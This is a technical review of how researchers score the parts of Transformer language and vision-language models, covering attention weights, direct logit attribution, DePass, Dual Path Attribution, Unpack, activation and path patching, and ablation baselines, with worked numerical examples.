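# Scoring the components of Transformers: attribution methods, their findings and the missing common theory

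## Transformer components and what it means to score them

A Transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models and most models that answer questions about images. It consists of a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block (FFN or MLP in many papers), which processes each position separately. To learn how such a network arrives at an output, researchers often score its parts. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls this component attribution. A component can be anything from a single neuron to a whole layer, and its score measures how much it contributes to a given output.

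A component's score depends on the component itself, the inputs the researcher chose, what counts as the output, and what the researcher puts in the component's place for comparison.

### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token in the vocabulary has a learned vector, or list of numbers, called its embedding. The model begins by replacing each token in the prompt with its embedding. An embedding has a few hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

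Most later work describes what happens next using the terms of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study of very small Transformers from the AI company Anthropic. Each token position has a running sum, which starts as the token's embedding. Every attention head and feed-forward block reads from the current sums and adds its own vector. Elhage and colleagues call the running sum the residual stream and think of it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. Nothing overwrites the stream, so a component can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative. They saw hints that some heads and neurons do this.

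For a single layer the update is

X_new = X_old + attention output + feed-forward output

where X is a table with one row per token position. The feed-forward block takes its input from the stream after the attention output has joined it. A change in the attention output therefore changes the feed-forward output of the same layer, and usually that of every later layer too. The sum is exact, but its terms are not independent of each other.

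After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by another learned matrix, which yields one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) split the logit of any token into one term per attention head, one per feed-forward block and one for the original embedding, using the fact that multiplication by a matrix distributes over a sum. However, most models also rescale the stream before each block and before the final multiplication, and the scale depends on everything in the stream. The split therefore holds only if one treats that scale as a constant.

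### What heads and feed-forward blocks compute

An attention head multiplies the stream vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at every position up to and including i, divides by the square root of the key's length, and applies softmax. The results are the attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. The head then adds up the value vectors in proportion to their weights, multiplies the total by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream:

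head output at i = Σ over j ≤ i of (weight on j) × (vector at j) × W_V × W_O

Here W_V is the matrix that produces the values and W_O is the output matrix. A standard test prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". GPT-2-small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still use as a test bed, continues with "John". A head whose query at the last position matches the key at "John" can carry information about that name to the last position, where the model predicts the next word. The attention weights determine where the information comes from, while W_V and W_O determine what the head takes and what it adds. A layer runs many heads in parallel, each in a small space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, and adds their outputs together.

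A feed-forward block multiplies the stream vector at one position by a matrix, typically producing a vector with four times as many entries, and passes each entry through a non-linear function. Each resulting value is the activation of one neuron. A second matrix maps the activations back to the width of the stream. Ferrando and colleagues show that the block's output is a sum over neurons. Every neuron has a fixed output vector, and its activation sets how much of that vector the block adds. On a common reading, each neuron responds to a pattern in its input, and its output vector holds what the model adds when the pattern occurs. The block's output can therefore be split into contributions from single neurons, just as the attention output can be split into contributions from single heads.

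The non-linear function makes scoring difficult. In an invented model, the stream holds a single number, starting at 0. A head adds 2. A feed-forward block then adds whatever the stream holds in excess of 1, which is 1, so the output is 3. The head's own term in the sum is 2. But if someone deletes the head, the stream stays at 0, the feed-forward block adds nothing either, and the output falls from 3 to 0, which gives the head a score of 3. Deleting the block lowers the output by 1, so the two deletion scores sum to 4, more than the whole output, even though every calculation is correct.

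### Images as tokens

Vision-language models take images as well as text, and the common design leaves the language model itself almost unchanged. A separate network, the vision encoder, divides the image into square patches and computes a vector for each, so an image of H by W pixels with patches P pixels wide gives HW/P² vectors. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into patches of 14 by 14, which gives a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patch vectors. Averaging over neighbouring patches reduces these to 256, and a learned linear map brings them to the width of the language model's stream. The language model then processes them as it does tokens. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors enter the context "like the embedding of any other token".

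The update equation carries over, and researchers can compute the same scores as in a text-only model. But one image may supply 256 positions and the question about it only a dozen, so a score averaged over all positions mostly reflects the image positions.

Some recent models also add image information at layers above the input. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes DeepStack, a mechanism that feeds features from several layers of the vision encoder into corresponding layers of the language model. In the 8B version these are the first three layers, as *Counting Circuits* (2026) reports. The Granite models do something similar, and *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three implementations across nine models. In all of them, the update equation needs an extra term at the layers that receive these features. That term belongs to no attention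 head or feed-forward block, and if an additive decomposition of the logits omits it, the remaining terms will not sum to the logits.

### The general form of a component score

Suppose a researcher wants to score one attention head on the Mary and John prompt. As the output measure she takes the logit difference, the logit for "John" minus the logit for "Mary". The model gives 3.5 (the figures are invented). She runs it again with the head's output replaced by its average over many similar prompts, and gets 2.0. The head's score on this prompt is 1.5. In general:

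score of c = average over inputs x of [ m(x) − m(x, with the output of c set to r) ]

Here c is the component, m is the output measure, and r is the comparison state, meaning what the component's output would otherwise have been. The score also depends on the set of inputs and the rule for averaging, so it has five arguments.

Most published definitions are versions of this. Ferrando and colleagues leave the measure of difference open and list several sources for r. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines importance as the gap in performance on a chosen task between the model without the component and the full model. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) subtracts the normal run's result from the altered run's. When the measure is a logit difference, a head that helps the right answer therefore gets a negative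 score, so a reader comparing two papers also has to check the sign convention.

Changing any argument of the score can change the result. A head that raises the logits of "John" and "Mary" equally scores 0 on their logit difference, but it may still raise the probability of "John" by lowering the probabilities of other words. A head that adds 2 to the metric on half the prompts and subtracts 2 on the rest has an average score of 0 but an average absolute score of 2.

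The comparison state may bias a component's score more than any other choice in the method. It can be zero, an average, or the component's output on a different prompt (activation patching). Li and Janson tried several on GPT-2-small with prompts of the Mary and John type. For the median component, replacing its output with the best available constant did only 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero. They attribute the extra damage from zeros to misleading information that the replacement inserts, rather than to the loss of useful information. If they are right, a score based on zeros largely measures how much inserting zeros disrupts the rest of the network.

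A few scores are defined without an explicit replacement. For example, using the head's own term in the logit sum as its score amounts to comparing the head's output with a zero vector while everything after it stays frozen.

### Estimand and estimator

Statisticians distinguish between an estimand, an estimator and an estimate. Suppose someone wants to know the average time her weekday morning drive to work takes over the year. That average is the estimand. She times ten drives and takes the mean. This procedure is the estimator, and the result, 34 minutes, is the estimate. If her clock runs slow, or the ten days fell in the school holidays, the estimate is wrong. Her neighbour, who drives the same route on Sundays, reports 22 minutes. He has made no error, but his estimand is different, so timing more drives would not make the two figures agree.

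*The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) explains that regulators in Europe, the United States and several other jurisdictions require drug applications to state their estimands. It gives an estimand five attributes: a population, the treatments being compared, an outcome, a way of summarising that outcome, and a policy for handling events after treatment begins that affect what the outcome means or whether it exists. The first four correspond closely to a component score's inputs, comparison state, output measure and averaging rule.

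The fifth also has a counterpart, though a looser one. When a researcher removes a head, later components receive different inputs, and some of them may partly compensate for the removal. The researcher can let them respond or hold them at the values they had before the removal. In the one-number model above, that choice determines whether the result is 3 or 2.

Averaging a head's score over prompts that never call for the behaviour pulls the score towards zero. Kahan and colleagues discuss a similar case, a trial of fluid delivery during emergency bowel surgery in which some patients' operations are cancelled after they enter the trial. Including these patients pulls the measured effect towards zero, because the treatment cannot affect someone who never has surgery.

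Méloux and colleagues apply the statistical terms to Transformers. For one prompt and one chosen alteration of it, a researcher can compute a component's effect exactly by running the model both ways. But most claims are about a whole behaviour. The estimand is then the expected score over all the prompts and alterations that count as instances of the behaviour, and the mean over a finite dataset is an estimator of it. Exact computation requires two model runs for every connection between components on every sample, so many studies approximate each score from gradients, which means the scores they average are themselves estimates. Méloux and colleagues conclude that importance is "not a fixed property of the component", because it depends on how researchers draw the prompts and their altered versions.

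*What Is Your Estimand?*, an article for quantitative researchers in general, asks authors to define their target, or estimand, "in precise terms that exist outside of any statistical model". By that standard, "importance as measured by our method" is not an estimand, because it defines the target by the method used to estimate it.

### Uses of the scores, and the missing theory

People score components to understand, prune, edit and audit models. To understand a model, they use the scores to find which parts of the network carry out a given behaviour. For pruning, Ferrando and colleagues recount early studies which found that removing a significant fraction of a model's attention heads does not necessarily make it worse at its tasks. An engineer who wants a smaller model needs to know which heads can be removed. For editing, *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*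 (2024) estimates how removing each component would change a prediction, and uses the estimates to alter a model's behaviour without further training. For auditing, Zhang and colleagues describe a possible case in which scores for the input features do not reveal that a model relies on sensitive attributes, but component scores uncover neurons that encode biased patterns.

These purposes require estimating different quantities. Someone who prunes a head removes it permanently, so they need to know its effect across everything the model will later do. An auditor may care about a rare input on which the head causes harm, which an average can hide. An editor needs to know the effect of a particular change, which the effect of deleting the head may not predict well.

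Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention* that earlier statistical approaches gave valuable attribution-based insights but "often lack a unified theoretical basis". These approaches treat attention signals as measurable proxies and infer function from distributions, correlations and controlled interventions. Xi, Tian and colleagues' remedy draws on geometry and information theory.

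Li and Janson see no consensus on how to remove a component, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of that field, finds none on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalizable. Méloux and colleagues take nearly the opposite view to Xi and colleagues. They think the work is not statistical enough, because its results seldom include any statement of uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues unify methods by grouping them by technique (perturbation, gradients, linear approximation). This should help researchers carry an algorithm from one area to another, but it does not make scores comparable, because two methods can share a technique and measure different things.

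A theory that made the scores comparable would have to state a quantity that the different methods estimate and the conditions under which they agree. A reader could then tell whether two scores conflict because one is wrong or because they measure different things. The one-number model illustrates this. Suppose the quantity to be estimated is the effect of deleting the head, which is 3. A researcher who wants to avoid the second run estimates it from the slope of the output. At the model's actual state, each extra unit from the head raises the output by 2, one unit directly and one through the feed-forward block. The head adds 2, so the estimate is 4. This is wrong because the block's response bends at 1; if the response were a straight line between the two states, the estimate would be exact. The head's own term in the sum, 2, measures only its direct contribution, which would match the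 deletion effect only if the block did not respond to the head. Someone who found 2, 3 and 4 in separate papers, each reported as the head's importance, could not tell which differences were errors.

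## Scores read from an ordinary forward pass

The scores that take the least compute use only numbers that a model already computes while it processes a prompt. The score of 2 in the one-number model was of this kind, since it is the number the head wrote. In a real Transformer, these scores can use the attention weights of every head, the vectors that heads and feed-forward blocks write, and the activation of every neuron. Nothing is removed or replaced to see how the output changes, so each score needs an argument for why it should be related to the output.

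### Attention weights

An attention weight scores a position for one head, but does not score the head itself. Suppose that on the Mary and John prompt, a head at the last position puts a weight of 0.6 on "John". This may suggest that the head is mostly using "John", but it doesn't measure how much the head contributes to the answer. Each head's weights sum to one, whether the head writes almost nothing or determines the answer.

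In 2019 researchers disputed even the narrower reading. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace studied text models that *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023) describes as simple recurrent networks with an attention mechanism. They found that the attention weights often correlated poorly with other measures of a word's importance, such as gradients. They also found very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They argued that if very different weights give the same answer, the original weights cannot be the explanation for it.

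Serrano and Smith, in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), ranked the inputs to attention and removed them in that order until the model's decision changed. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that, in their results, multiplying each attention weight by its gradient ranked the inputs better than the weight alone.

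Wiegreffe and Pinter objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had treated each attention weight as independent of the parameters that compute it. The trained model might never produce the alternative weights. They also rejected the demand that an explanation be unique. According to *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), they argued that attention can provide an explanation without being the only one.

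The search for alternative attention weights shows that the output can be insensitive to these weights while the rest of the network stays fixed. This is not very surprising in a recurrent network, where the vector at each word already carries information about its neighbours. The search doesn't show that the weights played no part in the prediction. The reply removes an argument against attention but doesn't establish that attention explains anything. None of the three studies examined Transformers.

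Transformers add a difficulty of their own. After the first layer, the vector at "John" also contains whatever earlier heads copied there, so a weight on that position in layer 10 is not a weight on the word. Abnar and Zuidema proposed two remedies in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). The first, attention rollout, averages the weights over the heads of each layer and multiplies the layers together:

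Ã_l = ½ A_l + ½ I

rollout = Ã_L × … × Ã_2 × Ã_1

Here A_l is the table of averaged weights in layer l, with one row per reading position. The identity matrix I stands for the residual stream, which carries each position's own vector forward.

In a rollout example with two tokens and two layers, position 1 can attend only to itself. In the first layer, position 2 puts 0.8 of its attention on position 1 and 0.2 on itself, which becomes (0.4, 0.6) after averaging with the identity matrix. In the second layer, it puts 0.4 on position 1 and 0.6 on itself, which becomes (0.2, 0.8). For the final vector at position 2, the rollout score of token 1 is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52, and that of token 2 is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Token 1 therefore scores higher, although the second layer alone gives more weight to position 2.

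The other remedy, attention flow, treats the same numbers as pipe capacities and computes the largest possible flow between the final position and each token. A route can carry no more than its narrowest pipe. Token 1 gets 0.2 by one route and 0.4 by the other, for a total of 0.6, and token 2 also gets 0.6.

Both methods assume that half of every vector comes from the same position's earlier vector, regardless of how much the attention heads added. They also ignore the feed-forward blocks and give the same scores for every output. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) illustrate the last point in *DePass* with the prompt "The capital of France is". Rollout gives 0.35 to the start-of-text marker and 0.13 to each of the five words, whether the continuation is "Paris" or "known".

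Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Path Attribution*, tested such scores on Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They removed tokens in order from the highest score to the lowest, restored them in the same order in a separate run, and tracked the probability of the correct answer as a percentage of its original value. Each method's result is the area under the restoration curve minus the area under the removal curve. On questions about a supplied passage, the average attention from the last position scored 72.4, close to the best method's 74.8 and far above the 1.8 of a random order. On film reviews, where many words carry the sentiment, it scored 11.5, compared with 30.2 for the best method. On factual completions, rollout scored 2.5, below the 8.6 of a random order. Raw attention therefore seems a decent guide to where a model finds an answer when that answer sits in one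 place, and a poor guide otherwise.

### The size of what a component writes

An attention weight says nothing about the vector it multiplies. Kobayashi and colleagues, in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), took the length of the product instead:

norm-based score of j for i = length of [ (weight on j) × (vector at j) × W_V × W_O ]

One method scores each position by multiplying its attention weight by the length of its transformed vector. A weight of 0.7 and a length of 0.1 give a score of 0.07, while a weight of 0.3 and a length of 5 give 1.5. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists this method among several responses to the problems of raw attention weights.

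The difference matters because of attention sinks, positions that attract a lot of attention but contribute very little. In text the sink is usually the first token, and researchers have found sinks among image tokens too. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) measured the effect in GPT-2-small on prompts of the Mary and John type. When they assigned credit by attention weight alone, the first position received 28.9% of the positive credit and ranked top on 32% of prompts. When they assigned it by what each position added along the direction of the layer's attention output, the first position's share fell to 18.8% and it never ranked top.

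One can score a head or neuron by the length of the whole vector it writes. This score needs no target token, but it ignores direction, so a head that pushes towards "Mary" scores as high as one that pushes equally hard towards "John". If a head writes (5, 0) and a later block writes (−5, 0), both score 5 even though their outputs cancel.

### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution measures how far each component's vector points towards the chosen output. It follows from the residual stream being a sum. Write e for the embedding at the last position, c_1 to c_n for what the components added there, and u for a token's output vector, its entry in the matrix that turns the stream into logits. Then:

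final vector = e + c_1 + … + c_n

logit difference = (final vector ÷ s) · (u_John − u_Mary)

score of c_k = (c_k ÷ s) · (u_John − u_Mary)

The number s is the scale of the final normalisation, which in many models is the root mean square of the final vector's entries. A learned weight for each entry is omitted here. The scores sum exactly to the logit difference if s is fixed at its value from the actual run.

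In an invented model with two dimensions, u_John is (1, 0) and u_Mary is (0, 1). The final vector is (7, 1), so s = √((49 + 1) ÷ 2) = 5.

| Part | Vector written | First entry minus second | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Head A | (5, 0) | 5 | 1.0 |
| Head B | (−1, 1) | −2 | −0.4 |
| Feed-forward block | (2, −1) | 3 | 0.6 |
| Sum | (7, 1) | 6 | 1.2 |

If only head A's vector is removed from the sum, the final vector becomes (2, 1) and s drops to 1.58. The logit difference falls by 0.57 to 0.63, although head A's score is 1.0. The two numbers differ because the score is computed with s fixed, while removing head A shrinks s and so increases the contributions of the remaining vectors.

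Suppose next that the feed-forward block comes after head A and writes nothing without it. Removing head A then leaves a final vector of (0, 2) and a logit difference of −1.41. "Mary" now has the higher logit, and head A's total effect is 2.61. Direct logit attribution still credits the full 0.6 to the block, even though the block's output depends on head A.

The omission is worst for early components, which act mostly through later ones. A head that writes only at an earlier position scores exactly zero, because its vector never enters the sum at the last position and another component has to carry the information there.

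The scores also depend on which output is being explained. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so Chen and colleagues subtract the average over the vocabulary from the target's logit. Raw target logits in GPT-2-small are around −100, and a method applied to them mostly explains the offset shared by all tokens. AttnLRP, an existing method that passes credit backwards by a fixed rule for each layer, ranked tokens usefully on 99% of their test sentences with the centred logit, but on only 6% with the raw logit.

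### Carrying credit through later components

Three recent methods try to include these indirect effects without rerunning the model with a component altered. All three rely on the observation that if attention weights, neuron activations and normalisation scales keep their values from the actual run, much of the remaining computation is linear, and one can trace part of a vector through it.

DePass works forwards. It splits the stream at every position into pieces, for example one per head of a given layer plus one for everything else. In each later layer, every piece passes through the value and output matrices with the original attention weights. A neuron's activation also stays fixed, and the method divides its output among the pieces. The share of piece m is

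exp(a_m) ÷ Σ exp(a_m′)

where a_m is the dot product of the piece with the neuron's input weights. At every layer the pieces sum to the actual stream.

That sum does not justify how the rule divides the output, because any shares that add to one would pass the same check. The rule gives a piece that contributes 0 to a neuron's input 12% of the output when the only other piece contributes 2. Hong and colleagues call the rule heuristic and defend it by its results. Masking the top tenth of tokens as ranked by this rule lowered the answer's probability by 80.8%, compared with 64.8% and 59.4% for two alternatives. This is a reasonable way to choose a working tool, but it defines the score by its performance on a masking test.

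Hong and colleagues also ranked heads and neurons in Llama-2-7B-chat and zeroed those at the top or bottom of the list. They report that DePass gave better rankings than vector size, activation size or a gradient-based estimate. In a more practical test, they placed a false statement before a factual question, which cut the same model's accuracy from 57.5% to 10.2%. Masking the tokens that DePass identified as responsible raised it to 43.1%, compared with 25.7% for an earlier method that masked tokens directly wherever a classifier detected untruthfulness. DePass did better in ten of twelve combinations of model and dataset, and both exceptions involved Alibaba's Qwen2. It scored the 11,008 neurons of one layer in 7 seconds, while deleting them one at a time took 321 seconds.

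Direct logit attribution compares every component with the same output direction. Dual Path Attribution, by Jantsch and colleagues (called Layer-wise Target Propagation in later versions of the paper), works backwards through the model to compute a separate direction for each layer and position. Each direction is adjusted for what later components do with a vector written there. A component's score is the dot product of its vector with the direction at that point. One forward and one backward pass score all components, however many there are. On the passage questions, this took 129 seconds, compared with 5,371 seconds for activation patching.

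The paper concentrates on a common type of feed-forward block in which each neuron multiplies two numbers, a gate and a content value, which makes credit for the result hard to divide. If the gate is 3 and the content 2, holding the gate fixed credits the whole 6 to the content, and holding the content fixed credits it all to the gate. Jantsch and colleagues trace both paths and give each a weight of one half. In attention, they give one half to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys, using a first-order approximation of the softmax. DePass, by contrast, gives queries and keys no credit.

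The model does not determine these weights, and the choice affects the results. On prompts of the Mary and John type, the component ranking scored 87.7 with equal weights, 30.0 with all credit given to content, and 113.5 with only 30% given to content. For tokens in film reviews, equal weights did best.

The next table gives the same kind of total score for rankings of heads and neurons in two models. "Facts" are short factual completions and "names" are prompts of the Mary and John type.

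| Ranking | Llama-3.1-8B, facts | Llama-3.1-8B, names | Qwen3-4B, facts | Qwen3-4B, names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 7.8 | 5.7 | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| Length of vector written | 67.2 | 65.0 | 47.6 | 28.7 |
| Activation size, heads only | 92.8 | 92.9 | 72.0 | 82.5 |
| Gradient-based estimate | 81.4 | 84.4 | 42.0 | 32.3 |
| Dual Path Attribution | 123.5 | 86.9 | 104.4 | 54.9 |

Ranking heads by the size of their activations, one of the simplest possible scores, does best on names in both models. Jantsch and colleagues point out that their own method finds the important components sooner. Restoring about 0.001% of components raises the answer's probability above 140% of its original value, and the probability falls again as components that oppose the answer are restored. A ranking scores higher on this test if it puts components that support the answer first and those that oppose it last.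 A total above 100 therefore doesn't indicate greater fidelity, since a model that is more confident than the original is not a faithful copy of it.

Their comparison with activation patching is more informative. They scored all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with both methods across 200 name prompts. The scores had a correlation of 0.80, and the methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, which they attribute to about 900 heads with almost no effect, whose order is largely noise. Among the heads with an effect, the rank correlation was 0.905, and the two methods agreed on every sign. For this task, then, the method can replace patching for finding the main heads.

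Chen and colleagues' method, Unpack, also works backwards, starting from the direct logit attribution scores. It treats every component as a lookup that uses selection weights to choose from a set of values. Attention weights select among positions, and activations select among the neurons' output vectors. With the selection weights fixed, Unpack first divides a component's credit among its values according to what each contributed to the output. It then passes each portion to the earlier components that produced the value or the selection score, and repeats this back to the embeddings. A head's credit is split equally among the paths through its queries, keys and values.

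Chen and colleagues checked the method in three ways:

- **Connections between components.** Before tracing any credit, they scored how strongly each component feeds later ones and compared this with the damage from cutting its output off from them. Within layers, the rank correlation averaged between 0.72 and 0.96 across five Pythia models, an openly released family, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.
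- **A known circuit.** Earlier patching work on GPT-2-small had established which heads feed which in the Mary and John task. For three such connections, Unpack found the expected kind of head in at least 95% of cases, with a median rank of 3 or better, once they excluded the heads of the first layer.
- **Tokens.** On 300 sentences it separated important from unimportant tokens slightly better than AttnLRP (0.085 against 0.066) and about as well as a method called Information Flow Routes (0.084).

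The exclusion in the second check matters because first-layer heads received high credit on every prompt, including control prompts in which no name repeats. One of them supplied 10.8% of the credit flowing into a group of later heads on the name prompts and 14.7% on the controls. The share from a fourth-layer head that patching had tied to the task fell from 4.4% to 0.2%. Chen and colleagues compare the first-layer heads to a constant term, which contributes to every output without being specific to any task. Only the control prompts exposed this, and the researchers had no matched controls for another task, comparing years. High credit on a single prompt is therefore weak evidence that a component is specific to the behaviour under study.

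### What fixed attention and gates leave out

A method that holds attention weights fixed can trace the information a head moved but cannot explain why the head attended to those positions. In the Mary and John circuit, some heads work mainly by changing the queries of later heads, which makes those later heads attend less to the repeated name. DePass gives them no credit for this. Hong and colleagues acknowledge the gap and explain that it is hard to close because an attention score is the product of a query and a key, so splitting each into M pieces yields M² terms.

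Unpack recovers this route. It ranked the name-suppressing heads first among the inputs to the later heads' queries, and only tenth among the inputs to their keys. But giving each branch a third of the credit is a convention, as are the halves and quarters used in Dual Path Attribution. Both methods also assign credit based on the attention pattern that occurred. If a head were missing, the softmax would redistribute the weights, possibly to a position that had received almost none.

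Fixed activations raise the same difficulty in feed-forward blocks. Suppose the stream in the one-number model starts at 1 instead of 0. The head adds 2, which makes 3, and the block adds the excess over 1, which is 2, so the output is 5. The head supplied two thirds of the block's input. If it receives two thirds of the block's output, its score is 2 + 1.33 = 3.33, and the starting value gets the remaining 1.67. But without the head, the block would add nothing and the output would be 1, a drop of 4. The head's score is smaller than this drop because dividing by shares credits the starting value with part of the block's output, although the starting value alone would not have activated the block.

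## Removing or replacing a component

A more direct way to score a component is to change its output and rerun the rest of the model, so that the change can affect later components. This takes at least one extra run per component, and the researcher has to decide what to replace the output with.

### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching takes the replacement from a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use "The Eiffel Tower is in" as a clean prompt, with the answer "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" as its corrupted partner, with the answer "Rome". The procedure is as follows:

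1. Choose a component and a token position, such as one feed-forward block at the last token of the landmark's name.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt, store the component's output at that position, and record the output measure, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome".
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the same measure.
4. Run the corrupted prompt again with the stored clean output in place of the component's own, and let everything after it recompute.
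5. Record the measure a third time and compute the recovery:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted prompt and 1 in the patched run. The recovery is (1 + 2) ÷ (4 + 2) = 0.5, so patching this one output restored half of the logit difference lost to the corruption. A negative value means the patch pushed the model further from "Paris". The two prompts should have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up.

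One can also patch a corrupted output into the clean run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that the two directions are not symmetric. Patching clean into corrupted tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted into clean tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Suppose two heads both detect a repeated name and the model needs only one of them. Corrupting either head in the clean run doesn't change the answer, so both seem irrelevant, but restoring either head in the corrupted run fully restores the answer, so both seem decisive. If the model needs both heads, the results are reversed.

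### Causal mediation analysis

Patching has a counterpart in medical statistics called causal mediation analysis, which separates a treatment's direct effect from its indirect effects. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, and the aspirin affects the disease too. Here the aspirin is the mediator. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated neurons and attention heads as mediators between a prompt and a model's output.

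They studied gender bias. After "The nurse said that", a GPT-2 model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. Write y(u) for the ratio on prompt u, u′ for the edited prompt, and z for the mediator. Then:

total effect = average over u of [ y(u′) ÷ y(u) − 1 ]

direct effect = average over u of [ y(u′, with z kept at its value on u) ÷ y(u) − 1 ]

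indirect effect = average over u of [ y(u, with z set to its value on u′) ÷ y(u) − 1 ]

The total effect for the nurse prompt is about 92.6. Computing the indirect effect is the same as activation patching. The researcher keeps the prompt the same and replaces one component's output with the output it would have had on the edited prompt. Computing these effects requires no statistical adjustment because a researcher can run the model on both versions of a sentence, whereas a doctor cannot observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

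The same split applies to the first one-number model, with deleting the head as the treatment, the block as the mediator, and effects measured as differences instead of ratios. The total effect is the drop of 3. The direct effect is 2, found by deleting the head while holding the block at 1. The indirect effect is 1, found by keeping the head but giving the block the output it would have had without the head. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here, but they may not in a non-linear model. Vig and colleagues found that they approximately did for the attention heads they studied.

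The joint effect of several components can differ from the sum of their individual effects. In GPT-2-small, the indirect effects of single neurons summed to 4.0, but replacing all neurons at once had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons combine synergistically. Some of the gap may come from measuring bias as a ratio. Two neurons that each double the ratio score 1 each, but together they quadruple it and score 3. In the same way, thousands of tiny effects that sum to 4.0 could compound to about 54 on a single prompt, even if the neurons' effects on the logits were additive. For attention heads, the joint effect and the sum differed by at most 11.3%.

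### Path patching and the indirect-object study

Activation patching changes a head's output for every later component at once, so it doesn't show which of those components matter. Path patching changes the output along only one route. To test whether head A affects head B's queries, a researcher computes what those queries would be if A produced its corrupted output and the other heads kept their clean outputs. The researcher then runs the model on the clean prompt, replacing only B's queries with the computed ones.

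Wang and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Interpretability in the Wild* to find the circuit behind the Mary and John prompts in GPT-2-small. The task is called indirect object identification, since "John" is the indirect object of "gave". They worked backwards from the logits. Three heads, called name movers, attend from the last position to "John" and copy it into the prediction. Two negative name movers lower the logit for "John". Path patching into the queries of the name movers then revealed four heads that make the name movers attend less to "Mary", the repeated name. Those four rely on earlier heads that signal the repetition. The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads.

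Zhang and Nanda later tried to recover the circuit by ordinary activation patching, one head at a time. They replaced the second "Mary" with "John" and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Every head they detected was in the published circuit, but they found at most one of the three name movers. They concluded that a full account needs both path patching and manual inspection.

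### What to put in the component's place

Researchers who remove a component altogether, instead of patching it, still have to supply some value. The usual choices answer different questions.

| Substitute | Question | How it can take the model outside its normal range |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What happens if the component writes nothing? | Later components may never have received a stream without its usual output |
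| Mean over many prompts | What does the part that varies between prompts contribute? | The average may be a vector that the component never writes |
| Output on another prompt | What does the information that differs between the two prompts contribute? | The vector is a normal one, but it may not fit the rest of the stream |
| Noise | How much depends on this information staying intact? | Training never produced such vectors |
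| Best constant (optimal ablation) | How well could the model do if this component ignored its input? | The constant may resemble nothing the component writes |

A component's mean output can be as unnatural as zero. If a head writes (1, 0) for half the prompts and (−1, 0) for the other half, its mean is (0, 0), which it never writes.

Optimal ablation, proposed by Li and Janson, searches for the constant that does the least damage:

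score of c = smallest value, over all constants a, of [ average loss with the output of c set to a ] − average loss of the full model

Zero and the mean are both constants, so neither can give a lower score than the best constant on the same data. Li and Janson interpret the extra damage from zeros as disruption, because the best constant removes just as much information about the prompt and does less harm. But the best constant, like the mean, keeps whatever the component contributes equally to every prompt. A component that always adds the same helpful vector therefore gets a score of zero, even though deleting it could ruin the model.

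When researchers use noise, they usually add it to the input embeddings of the key tokens, with a standard deviation about three times that of the embeddings. They then restore one component at a time. This method is convenient because it doesn't need a second prompt of matching length.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends patching in activations from another prompt rather than ablating in most situations, and suggests trying a range of corrupted prompts. However, a component's patching score is always relative to the chosen pair of prompts. For example, a component that encodes that the prompt is about a landmark will score zero if both prompts are about landmarks.

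### Changing the corruption and the output measure

Zhang and Nanda tested how much these choices affect the findings. In GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), they corrupted the subject of factual prompts either by adding noise or by swapping in another subject. They then restored five neighbouring feed-forward blocks at a time at the subject's last token. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, in line with an influential earlier claim about where such models process facts. With swapped subjects, the peak was barely visible. When they varied the number of blocks restored together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

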